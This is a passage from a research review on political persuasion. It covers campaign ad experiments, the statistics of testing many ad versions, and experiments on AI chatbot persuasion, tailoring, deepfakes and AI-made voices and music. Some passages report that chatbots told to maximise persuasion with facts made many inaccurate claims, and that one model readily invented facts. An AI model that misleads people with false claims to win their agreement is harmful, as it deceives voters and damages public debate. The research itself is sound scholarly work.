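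On average, an advertisement changed the rating of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. Democrats responded more to advertisements for their own side than to those for the other, but Republicans didn't, so even matching advertisements to viewers' party, the most obvious match, made no consistent difference.

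These experiments also show how researchers can come to believe in large effects. A few of the weekly results were many times the average. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* clarifies that the largest in the intended direction was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, and that another was nearly half a point in the wrong direction. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen these few and looked for reasons why some advertisements work so well and others backfire. Most of the variation was probably chance, even with at least 1,000 people a week, compared with fewer than 120 in each of Brader's experiments.

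Ads are also likely to have larger effects in a primary between two little-known Democrats than in a contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, about whom nearly everyone had an opinion. Brader also counted people who switched to the sponsor, while Coppock and colleagues measured the average change in vote intentions. These differences could explain part of the gap between 26 points and 0.7, but probably not all of it.

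In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Tappin, Slezak and colleagues (2024) analysed a larger archive of 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through a company called Swayable. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Because the researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, the results don't depend on which ones a campaign or journal chose to release. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, so the results may not hold for advertisements supporting Republicans.

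The average advertisement's immediate effect on vote choice was 2.3 points in the 2018 races for Congress and state offices, 1.2 points in similar races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Effects on real votes are probably smaller, because people forget, see rival messages and often don't watch to the end. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions in randomly selected precincts and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

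### Did emotional tone predict which advertisements worked?

To find out why some advertisements worked better than others, Tappin and colleagues had research assistants code features that scholars and campaigners think important, such as the emotions the advertisement appealed to, its tone, its speaker and its use of facts. They then checked whether each feature predicted persuasion in each of the three sets of races. Only one of the 39 checks gave a consistent result. Pushier advertisements improved candidates' ratings more in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't reliably change more votes.

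Swayable's own analysis, *What Persuades Voters?*, seems more favourable to emotion. It covers 1,146 advertisements and other items that the company tested around the 2020 election. In races below the presidency, items that featured themes such as anger, sadness or betrayal had average effects of roughly 2 points or more, compared with 0.9 points for the average item. But the company looked at many features without deciding beforehand which to test, so some were bound to look important by chance. It acknowledges that such patterns can't prove that a feature causes persuasion.

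The larger archive is the better evidence for a campaign that wants a rule such as "use anger", but it is weaker evidence against the idea that emotional cues work. Campaigns chose each advertisement's tone to suit the candidate and the moment, whereas Brader added cues to a fixed script at random. If nearly every professional also chooses music that fits the words, fit hardly varies across the archive, so the archive can't show whether fit matters.

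Tailoring advertisements to their audience also had little benefit. Swayable found that advertisements aimed at Black or Latino voters worked about as well on everyone else, and that a speaker who resembled the audience made little difference. Age was an exception, as an advertisement's effect on people under 25 was only weakly related to its effect on people 55 and over (r = 0.13). Many advertisements still persuaded both groups. None of these comparisons involved viewers' moods.

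### Choosing the best of many versions

Some advertisements work better than others, though nobody can reliably predict which. Tappin and colleagues estimate that the advertisements' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points in 2018, 0.5 points in the lower 2020 races and 0.3 points in the presidential race. These figures exclude the variation that comes from testing each advertisement on a limited number of people. A campaign can exploit the differences between advertisements by making several versions, testing them and running the winner, even if it doesn't know why that version works better.

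If the true effects of the advertisements follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best advertisement found with a perfect test is on average 1.16σ better than the mean when there are 5 versions, and 2.51σ better when there are 100. If σ is 0.5 points, those gains are 0.6 and 1.3 points, so making twenty times as many versions only slightly more than doubles the gain.

Real tests contain error, and the version with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. The reliability of a test, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences:

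ρ = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of each version's score. If k is the multiplier for the number of versions (1.16 for 5, 2.51 for 100), the winner's score is on average k × √(σ² + s²) above the mean. Only a fraction ρ of that lead is real, and multiplying the two gives the expected gain:

gain = k × σ × √ρ

The size of s depends on how many people see each version. Suppose individual answers on a 0-to-100 scale vary by 25 points around the average, after adjusting for party and similar characteristics. With 1,000 viewers per version, s is 25/√1,000, or about 0.8 points. If σ is 0.5, the reliability is only 0.28, and the gain from choosing the best of 100 versions falls from 1.3 points to 0.7.

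AI can make 100 versions cheaply, but the campaign still has to pay people to watch them. The table shows the expected gain, in points, when a campaign divides 10,000 test participants equally among the versions. The last column shows the gain from a perfect test.

| Races | Average effect | σ | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 | Best of 100, perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and state | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 3.76 |
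| 2020, Congress and state | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

In both sets of 2020 races, testing 100 versions does worse than testing 5, because with only 100 viewers per version, the top-scoring version wins mostly by chance. A campaign that wants to benefit from many AI-made versions therefore needs a much larger test.

Luck also explains some impressive claims. Swayable says the best advertisements in its data moved people by more than 5 points, but these are raw scores. If all 1,146 items had a true effect of exactly 1 point and each score had a standard error of 1.25 points, the top score would still be about 5 points.

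Even so, the realistic gains are large compared with the effects of advertising. A gain of 0.39 points on an average of 1.2 makes an advertisement about a third more persuasive. Tappin and colleagues use an estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per additional vote. If the improvement carried over fully to real viewing, it would lower that to about $150, not counting the cost of the test. Their simulations suggest that campaigns should spend roughly 10 to 13% of their media budgets on making and testing alternatives. This assumes that effects in surveys shrink in proportion when advertisements run for real, which nobody has tested properly.

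A campaign might try to use fewer participants by having experts choose the best version. The same formula applies if √ρ, the correlation between a version's score and its true effect, is replaced by the correlation between the experts' ranking and the true effects. Swayable had Yale students trained by political scientists predict which items would work. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.1 with the measured effects in races below the presidency and 0.0 in every other category. Errors in the measured effects make these correlations somewhat weaker than the correlations with the true effects, but selection by judgement would still have gained very little.

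The calculation also assumes that new versions differ as much as the advertisements in the archive, which came from 51 campaigns and made many different arguments. A hundred AI-made versions of one script that changed only the music and colours would probably differ much less. If σ among them were 0.1 points, even a perfect test of all 100 would gain only 0.25 points, and a test with 100 viewers per version would gain about 0.01. To benefit from making many versions, a campaign would have to use AI to test different arguments, stories and speakers, not just different moods.

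## Experiments on AI-written persuasion

Campaigns can use AI to vary a message's arguments as well as its mood, but most experiments on AI persuasion have concentrated on arguments. In these experiments, a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a message or holds a typed conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, points out that campaign emails, texts and advertisements usually try to provoke feelings such as fear, anger and hope. The chatbots in recent experiments, by contrast, did best when they were calm and cited evidence.

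### Facts against stories

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and then rated it again. The positions covered 707 issues, and the chats averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

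The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present facts and evidence, to tell personal stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. Models told to use facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. No other instruction, including storytelling, beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse.

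The table shows how much this and other changes added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

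The second row shows the best-of-many method from the previous section, applied to every reply. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the participant's mind most. For commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike. The gain from computing power is also less certain for commercial models, because each company tunes its models differently. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size, differed by 3.5 points.

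Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in the conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its strength is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

### Why this points to the central route

Participants had a reason to pay attention, and they changed their minds more when they received more information relevant to the issue. This is roughly the ELM's central route. Earlier experiments are consistent with this. In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested written messages on 4,829 people and found that AI messages changed attitudes about as much as messages by ordinary people. They also found that AI messages were more persuasive when readers thought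 the author used facts, logic and a dispassionate voice, while human messages were more persuasive when the author seemed original.

But a large number of claims can also work as a cue, because it makes a case look strong even to someone who hasn't examined any of them. In the earlier formula, extra claims might increase either q, the pull of the arguments, or c. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the strength of the claims while keeping their number constant, much as psychologists did in the mood experiments. The experiments on 707 issues varied the instructions instead.

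Packing in facts also made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved opinions by 15.9 points. They made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

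The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign that uses such a chatbot therefore risks a public correction without gaining anything from the errors. Careful thought would not have protected participants much, since few people can check a statistic about hospital waiting times from memory.

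### Against champion debaters

If AI persuades by supplying information, it should lose its advantage when it has to write as slowly and briefly as a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted with an AI or a human without knowing which. The human persuaders included random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

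The AI, instructed to use facts, moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for the random workers, 6.9 for the canvassers, 7.2 for the tournament's best performers and 8.3 for the debaters. Most of the debaters then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could have been due to chance.

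The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of their enjoyment of the conversation and of how well their partner understood them fell only about half as much.

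This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, though slowing the AI also made participants wait for each reply and gave them less to read. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against length alone being responsible. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, but the persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment of instructions to models.

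In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. They argue that if the AI had simply overwhelmed people before they could think of objections, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. This is a reasonable inference from the ELM, but the data can't show which effect faded faster, because the remaining human effect could be as high as 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original.

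### Tailoring by language model

Giving a model information about the participant added less than any other change in the table above. This is surprising, given the hundreds of experiments in which matching a message to people's motives helped. It also conflicts with the early case for AI tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) made that case with studies of 1,788 people in total. The researchers gave a model short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants then said which advertisement was more effective. Extraverted people leaned towards the extraverted one, and there were similar preferences for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness.

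However, preferring one advertisement to another isn't the same as changing an attitude. Both advertisements also targeted a personality type, so this comparison can't show whether either would have done better than a good advertisement written for everyone.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) included that missing comparison. GPT-4 wrote each participant one of three kinds of 200-word political message: one tailored to their age, party and other characteristics, one tailored to the wrong characteristics, or the best message it could write for a general audience. The table shows how many points each kind moved opinions compared with a control group.

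| Issue | Right characteristics | Wrong characteristics | For anybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the tailored message did no better than the general one, and the difference between them could be due to chance. On NATO, messages tailored to people's correct characteristics beat those tailored to incorrect ones by 4.6 points, but the general message did better than both. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may represent the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, or reduce their members to a stereotype. It is also possible that the strongest case for a policy is much the same for everyone.

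That last explanation matches what Swayable found with advertisements for Black and Latino voters. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* makes the case for tailoring in live debates, but accepts that it depends on groups responding differently to the same message and that other researchers dispute whether they do.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored messages with conversations. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on politics in schools, GPT-4 tried to change participants' views. Some participants read either a general message or one tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions to bring out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind.

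The messages and conversations mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, with no significant effect on attitudes to immigration, although Argyle and colleagues had expected it to be the strongest. They had intended the conversations to make people think harder, and they conclude that theories of elaboration and of tailoring may need revision.

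The result does not count strongly against the ELM, because the model predicts that more thought helps only when the arguments are strong, and people who are paid to read a message may already be thinking about as hard as people who chat. The motivational interview's weak performance also fits the information explanation, because it was the only version in which GPT-4 offered no arguments of its own. Differences in the amount of information might also explain why conversation beat a single message by about 3 points in the 707-issue experiments but not here, though nobody has tested this directly.

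The results of these studies on tailoring are more consistent than they seem. Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences much below 1.5 points, whereas the experiments with 76,977 people were large enough to detect a gain of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). If opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points, as in the earlier example, that gain is less than 0.02 standard deviations. In the meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, messages that matched people's motives beat generic ones by about 0.35 standard deviations. The gap may be partly because each message in the meta-analysis was written around a single motive, while the language models received a list of facts about a person and had to work out how to use them.

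### Changing the emotional tone

None of this tailoring used the participant's mood. A few recent experiments have varied the emotion in AI-written text, and one was designed to match that emotion to the participant's mood.

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had GPT-4o rewrite arguments to be more or less emotional without changing their content. Readers compared an emotional argument with a plain one for the same position, and also compared versions in which one or both had been rewritten. If a reader prefers a moving speech about refugees to a dry one, but no longer does after GPT-4o tones down the moving speech, the emotion was making it more convincing.

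In 54 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the collection of arguments, changing the emotion did not affect which text readers found more convincing. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In a German collection of arguments about subjects such as health, law and finance, emotion hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. Some readers would have changed their answers anyway, so comparing how often emotion helped and hurt is more informative than the share of unchanged answers. The study measured how convincing people found a text, and all the arguments in a comparison supported the same side, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their opinion.

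*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's personality affects charitable giving. Each of the 360 participants talked to one of eight chatbots, which were optimistic or pessimistic, emotional or rational, and authoritative or submissive. The chatbot's overall personality did not affect donations. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and trusted it less but tended to give more, so their feelings about the chatbot were a poor guide to how much they gave.

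Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closest to audience matching. They put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that recorded heart rate and pupil size, and had each person argue with a chatbot four times. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. On a seven-point scale, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position in these conversations than in the other two. They moved at least one point towards it in 53% of the adapted conversations, compared with 26% of the others.

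On a 0-to-100 scale, this would be a gain of 9.5 points, more than twenty times the gain from other personal information in the 707-issue experiments. With 24 people, though, the 95% interval runs from 1 to 18 points. A more basic problem is that the chatbot received neither the measurements nor the instructions in the other two conversations, so any benefit may have come just from telling it to choose a tone. It also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, and a chatbot that asserts more may persuade more, whatever the listener's mood. A better comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate. If its advantage remained, matching would not be the cause.

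Even a clear result would not have shown that the chatbot recognised emotions. Wei and colleagues treat the measurements as ambiguous hints, since anger, fear or interest can each make a heart race.

### Attitudes and actions

Campaigns want people to vote, donate or volunteer, and the messages that change opinions most may not be the best at getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation.

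Compared with people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus payment.

The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight of the second. The approximate 95% intervals are wide (−0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The results for individual instructions are stronger evidence that the two effects differ. In the second experiment, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, at 16.2 points.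 The best way to get signatures was an instruction that let the AI combine all the techniques, at 23.7 points.

One of the eight instructions was to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice. Like most of the others, it increased signing by between 16 and 21 points. Emotional appeals can therefore get people to act, but on this evidence they aren't much more effective than most other approaches.

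The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. Brader's uplifting music and pictures had a similar effect. Emotional AI content might therefore help a campaign even if it changes few opinions, because many supporters need only some encouragement to act. But signing a petition at the end of a paid survey takes a minute, while voting may take an hour on a working day.

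The contest with human experts also tested donations. People who talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that used to work for the charity gave 7 pence more. The AI was told to explain what an individual donation achieves, so the right kind of information may still encourage action, even though facts about the issue did relatively little. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

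### Chatting for pay and scrolling for fun

These experiments are weak evidence about emotional cues that people encounter while scrolling, because participants were paid to read a message or chat for ten minutes and so were thinking about it. The ELM can explain why stories lost to facts in an attentive conversation, and the same stories might persuade better than facts in a feed. The researchers also usually didn't check how people were thinking. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), studies in this field almost exclusively report outcomes, such as attitude change, and not the psychological processes behind them.

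A sceptic can reply that the prediction is partly about AI, and that in these experiments AI's measured advantage over people has so far come from quickly supplying many relevant claims to someone willing to read them. A short campaign video has no room for that. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 15-second voice-over contains about 40 words, fewer than the slowed-down AI wrote in a single reply. However, the slowed-down AI still did as well as coached champion debaters, without weeks of preparation or prize money, so a campaign could save a great deal on writers even if AI had no advantage in persuasion.

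## Experiments with AI-generated images, voices and video

A short campaign video has little room for facts, so it has to rely more on its pictures, voices and music. Researchers have compared AI-made material of this kind with either text or human-made material. Some asked people about their opinions or votes, while others asked only whether people liked a message or found it credible.

### AI-made video and images against text

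Survey experiments on foreign policy usually give participants a short written scenario and then ask for their views. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports a preregistered test of whether AI video would present scenarios better. Participants received a scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text or a short text.

The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to stir the strongest feelings and change policy preferences the most. All three long versions did better than the short one on every measure except attentiveness.

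The experiment directly tested persuasion by measuring changes in policy preferences. Plain text persuaded people about as well as the video, so the extra detail in the long versions probably mattered more than the pictures and sound. That would fit the chatbot experiments, in which information accounted for most of the persuasion. But the result doesn't rule out a small advantage for video. Human-made video is more persuasive than its transcript by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and an experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference that small 80% of the time.

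In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) compared text with AI-generated still images and with real video taken out of context. In December 2023 they showed 982 Americans mock news articles with two false stories. One claimed that a missile had struck flight MH370, the airliner that disappeared in 2014, and the other that Putin and Zelenskyy had agreed a peace deal. Participants reported how credible they found the articles, how likely they were to engage with them and what emotions they felt.

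For the MH370 story, the format made no difference. For the Ukraine story, real video was more credible and engaging than text, while AI images rarely did better than either. Participants' emotions didn't differ by format for either story, which weakens the first claim in the chain, that an emotional cue evokes a mood. However, Hameleers and van der Meer chose the pictures to illustrate a news story, not to frighten or sadden anyone, and the AI images date from 2023.

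Other experiments on false stories also found that format matters little. Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025), in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, found that misleadingly edited real video was no more credible than false text or images. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. Some saw a deepfake of Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, and others received the same kind of scandal as audio, text or an impersonator's sketch. The deepfake deceived about 42% of its viewers, no more than the other formats.

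But how credible people find a video is a poor measure of how much it persuades them. *Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment in which 802 people saw a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video in a false context, all showing the same politician and the same false message. People found the deepfake hard to believe, yet it left them with a false impression of the facts and a worse opinion of the politician. Simple association could explain this, since viewers can come to link an unpleasant feeling with a person even if they doubt that the scene happened. So a campaign that only wants to damage an opponent may not need a convincing fake.

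Format also made no significant difference to persuasion, trust or engagement in *Future You* (2025), where participants talked to an AI-generated version of their future selves through text, voice or an animated avatar. But each group had only about 23 people, so the experiment would often miss a difference of less than 0.8 standard deviations, and video usually adds far less than that.

Audio may be an exception. *Seeing and Hearing*, a thesis on AI-generated political media, found that people trusted audio more than images or video. It also suggests that excitement may make audiences less sceptical, which would support the claim that emotion reduces scrutiny. However, the experiment varied format and realism, not people's excitement or the strength of the arguments, so it can't test this.

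### AI-made against human-made advertisements

The most relevant test for campaigns is a 2024 trial by Higher Ground Labs, which funds progressive political technology in the US. *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) explains that several agencies submitted 15 advertisements, made with four levels of AI use. These were short videos and images about abortion, meant to influence the presidential vote. The final analysis included 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states, who each saw either one of the advertisements or a placebo.

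The AI-made advertisements sometimes did as well as the human-made ones, but not consistently. Results improved steadily as AI use increased, and the tests showed no backlash against it. Higher Ground Labs concludes that AI can save time and money without making advertisements less persuasive. The organisation invests in AI for campaigns, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion, though it also reports that savings are not guaranteed.

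The trend across the four levels is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. Different agencies worked at different levels, and teams with more AI expertise did better, so the trend may reflect the people as much as the tools. There were also only about four advertisements at each level. Suppose that the participants were divided equally, so that about 2,370 saw each advertisement, and that individual answers vary by 25 points, as in the earlier examples. Each advertisement's score then has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If true effects also vary by 0.3 points, as they did in the 2020 presidential race, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 0.4 points:

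√(0.3² + 0.5²) × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.4

Two levels would have to differ by about 0.8 points for the difference to be statistically significant, which is as large as the whole effect of an average presidential advertisement in 2020. The trial can therefore rule out a large loss from using AI, but not a modest gain or loss.

A newer test found a disadvantage for AI, although it used advertisements for brands, not candidates. In Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), the market research company and Syracuse University compared 10 existing 30-second advertisements with 10 AI-made counterparts. Google's Gemini inferred the creative brief behind each original and wrote a shot list for a new advertisement. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 then produced it, with no human editing. Ipsos showed the advertisements to 3,000 Americans in a distracting setting meant to resemble normal viewing.

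The human-made advertisements scored 14% higher on an index of short-term sales impact and 17% higher on an index of long-term brand strength. Viewers' direct ratings were closer. For example, 55% found the human-made advertisements entertaining, compared with 48% for the AI-made ones. On a combined measure of empathy and fitting in, the human-made advertisements scored 55% and the AI-made ones 54%.

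Ipsos also found a much larger gap on emotion, with 46% of people saying that advertisements made without AI are more emotionally engaging and 18% saying that those made with it are. But only a quarter of the people who had seen an AI-made advertisement were even somewhat confident that it was one, and nobody confirmed it for them. The answers probably reflect people's general opinion of AI advertising rather than their feelings about the advertisements they had just watched.

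Individual advertisements provide better evidence of an emotional weakness. The brief for a Fiat advertisement asked for an energetic, rebellious tone with a pulsing soundtrack, and the AI version was among the least emotionally stirring of the 20. The most effective was a heartwarming, human-made holiday story for the pet-supplies company Chewy. In Greenwood (2026), *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, the Syracuse researcher Adam Peruta observes that AI did best when an advertisement presented a clear problem and a solution. If politics works the same way, campaigns would gain more by using AI for plain policy messages than for moving stories, which is the opposite of what the prediction implies.

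This was a hard test for AI, because its ads were made with almost no human help and compared with ads from professional agencies. A campaign would more likely have an editor choose the best clips and replace a dull soundtrack. Ten pairs of ads is also a small sample, however many people watch them, and Ipsos sells the testing tool that produced the scores. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes the outcome as a prediction of short-term sales, and neither index measures how people would vote.

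Data from real advertising are more favourable to AI. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard studied more than 16 billion views of online display advertisements, according to a summary by the Munich university. AI-made advertisements that looked human-made drew more clicks than human-made ones or those that looked artificial. But they may simply have been the best made, and clicks measure interest rather than changes of opinion.

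### Synthetic speakers and voices

Replacing only the speaker in a video gives a cleaner comparison than making a new advertisement from scratch, which can differ from a human-made one in script, pictures and pace all at once. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a study run by Utah Valley University's national-security and public-policy centres. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing assistance measure. Each person then watched a video for or against the measure, with either a real speaker or a deepfake version, and answered again.

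Amacher and colleagues found no significant difference in opinion change between real and synthetic videos, and viewers rated the synthetic speakers about as credible as the real ones. They conclude that deepfakes influenced voters just as effectively as real media. Their measure can't support so strong a claim, because they counted the size of each person's change and ignored its direction. Suppose one video moves every viewer a point towards its position, while another moves half its viewers a point towards its position and half a point away. Both produce an average change of one point, but only the first persuades viewers overall.

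The study also had no control group that watched no video. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so some of the change would have appeared without any video. With about 316 people watching each kind of speaker, the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 0.22 standard deviations, which is about twice the usual advantage of video over text. A safer conclusion is that the synthetic speakers had no large disadvantage. The researchers chose a subject that was unlikely to arouse strong emotions, so the study doesn't show whether a synthetic speaker can frighten or move people as well as a real one.

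Voices are easier to test in isolation, because an editor can put a new voice-over on the same pictures. Grow Progress' *Can AI Voices Persuade Voters?* reports two such tests, apparently from August 2023, by a message-testing company and an advertising agency. Each test used four voice-overs of one advertisement. The first advertisement blamed Republicans for high drug prices, and the second attacked their position on abortion. The table shows how many points each version added to the Democratic vote, compared with a placebo.

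| Voice-over | Drug prices | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Human woman | +9 | −3 |
| Human man | +7 | +4 |
| AI, female | +1 | 0 |
| AI, male | +9 | −2 |

On drug prices, the human voices averaged 8 points and the AI voices 5. However, the two AI voices differed by 8 points, so the choice of voice seems to have mattered more than whether AI produced it. Most of the abortion results were not statistically significant. Three of the four drug-price results are suspiciously large, at least three times the average effects in the Swayable archive. A different voice reading over the same 15 seconds of video is unlikely to add 8 points.

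The companies had expected AI to do worse because both scripts were emotional appeals that needed the right tone. Their results neither confirm nor refute this. Grow Progress points out that the voices also differed in the emotion they conveyed, and recommends that future tests have one narrator read the same script in several emotional tones.

OpenAI ran a larger test, with more than 3,800 people in states without competitive Senate races, before releasing the voice version of GPT-4o (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). Audio clips with the AI voice changed political opinions 78% as much as human audio clips did. A week later, the effect of the AI clips was close to zero (−0.72%). OpenAI rated the voice as a low risk for persuasion, but it had an interest in showing that its product was safe. Still, the rapid fading fits the ELM, under which attitudes formed with little thought fade quickly, although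 OpenAI did not measure how hard people were thinking.

### Changing the emotion

All of these experiments compare either different media or content from different makers. Fewer experiments vary the emotion in AI-generated material, and those that do mostly measure outcomes other than political attitudes.

Music is the easiest cue for campaigns to add. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) compared tracks from the AI music generator Suno with tracks by a composer at Myndstream, a company that makes music for relaxation and wellbeing. Suno and the composer received the same two briefs, one for a calming piece and one for an uplifting piece. In September 2024, 152 people listened to the four tracks and chose which track in each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the intended emotion.

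Preferences were nearly even, with 51% of listeners preferring the AI music and 43% the composer's. But 59% thought the composer's music conveyed the emotion better, compared with 34% for the AI music. This gap came mainly from the uplifting music. Among listeners who didn't know who had made the tracks, 51% found the AI version more effective for the calming piece, but only 12% did for the uplifting one.

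A campaign that tests its soundtracks by asking which one people like could therefore choose one that arouses less feeling. But the researchers used only two tracks of each kind and took Suno's first output without editing it. One of the two authors works for Myndstream, which competes with AI music.

*Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes EROS, a system that edits a photograph to evoke a pleasant or unpleasant feeling while keeping the scene recognisable. For example, it turned a field of flowers into a barren landscape. EROS predicts whether an image is pleasant or unpleasant, finds the part responsible, and replaces it with something that tends to evoke the desired feeling. It also records which changes worked for each viewer.

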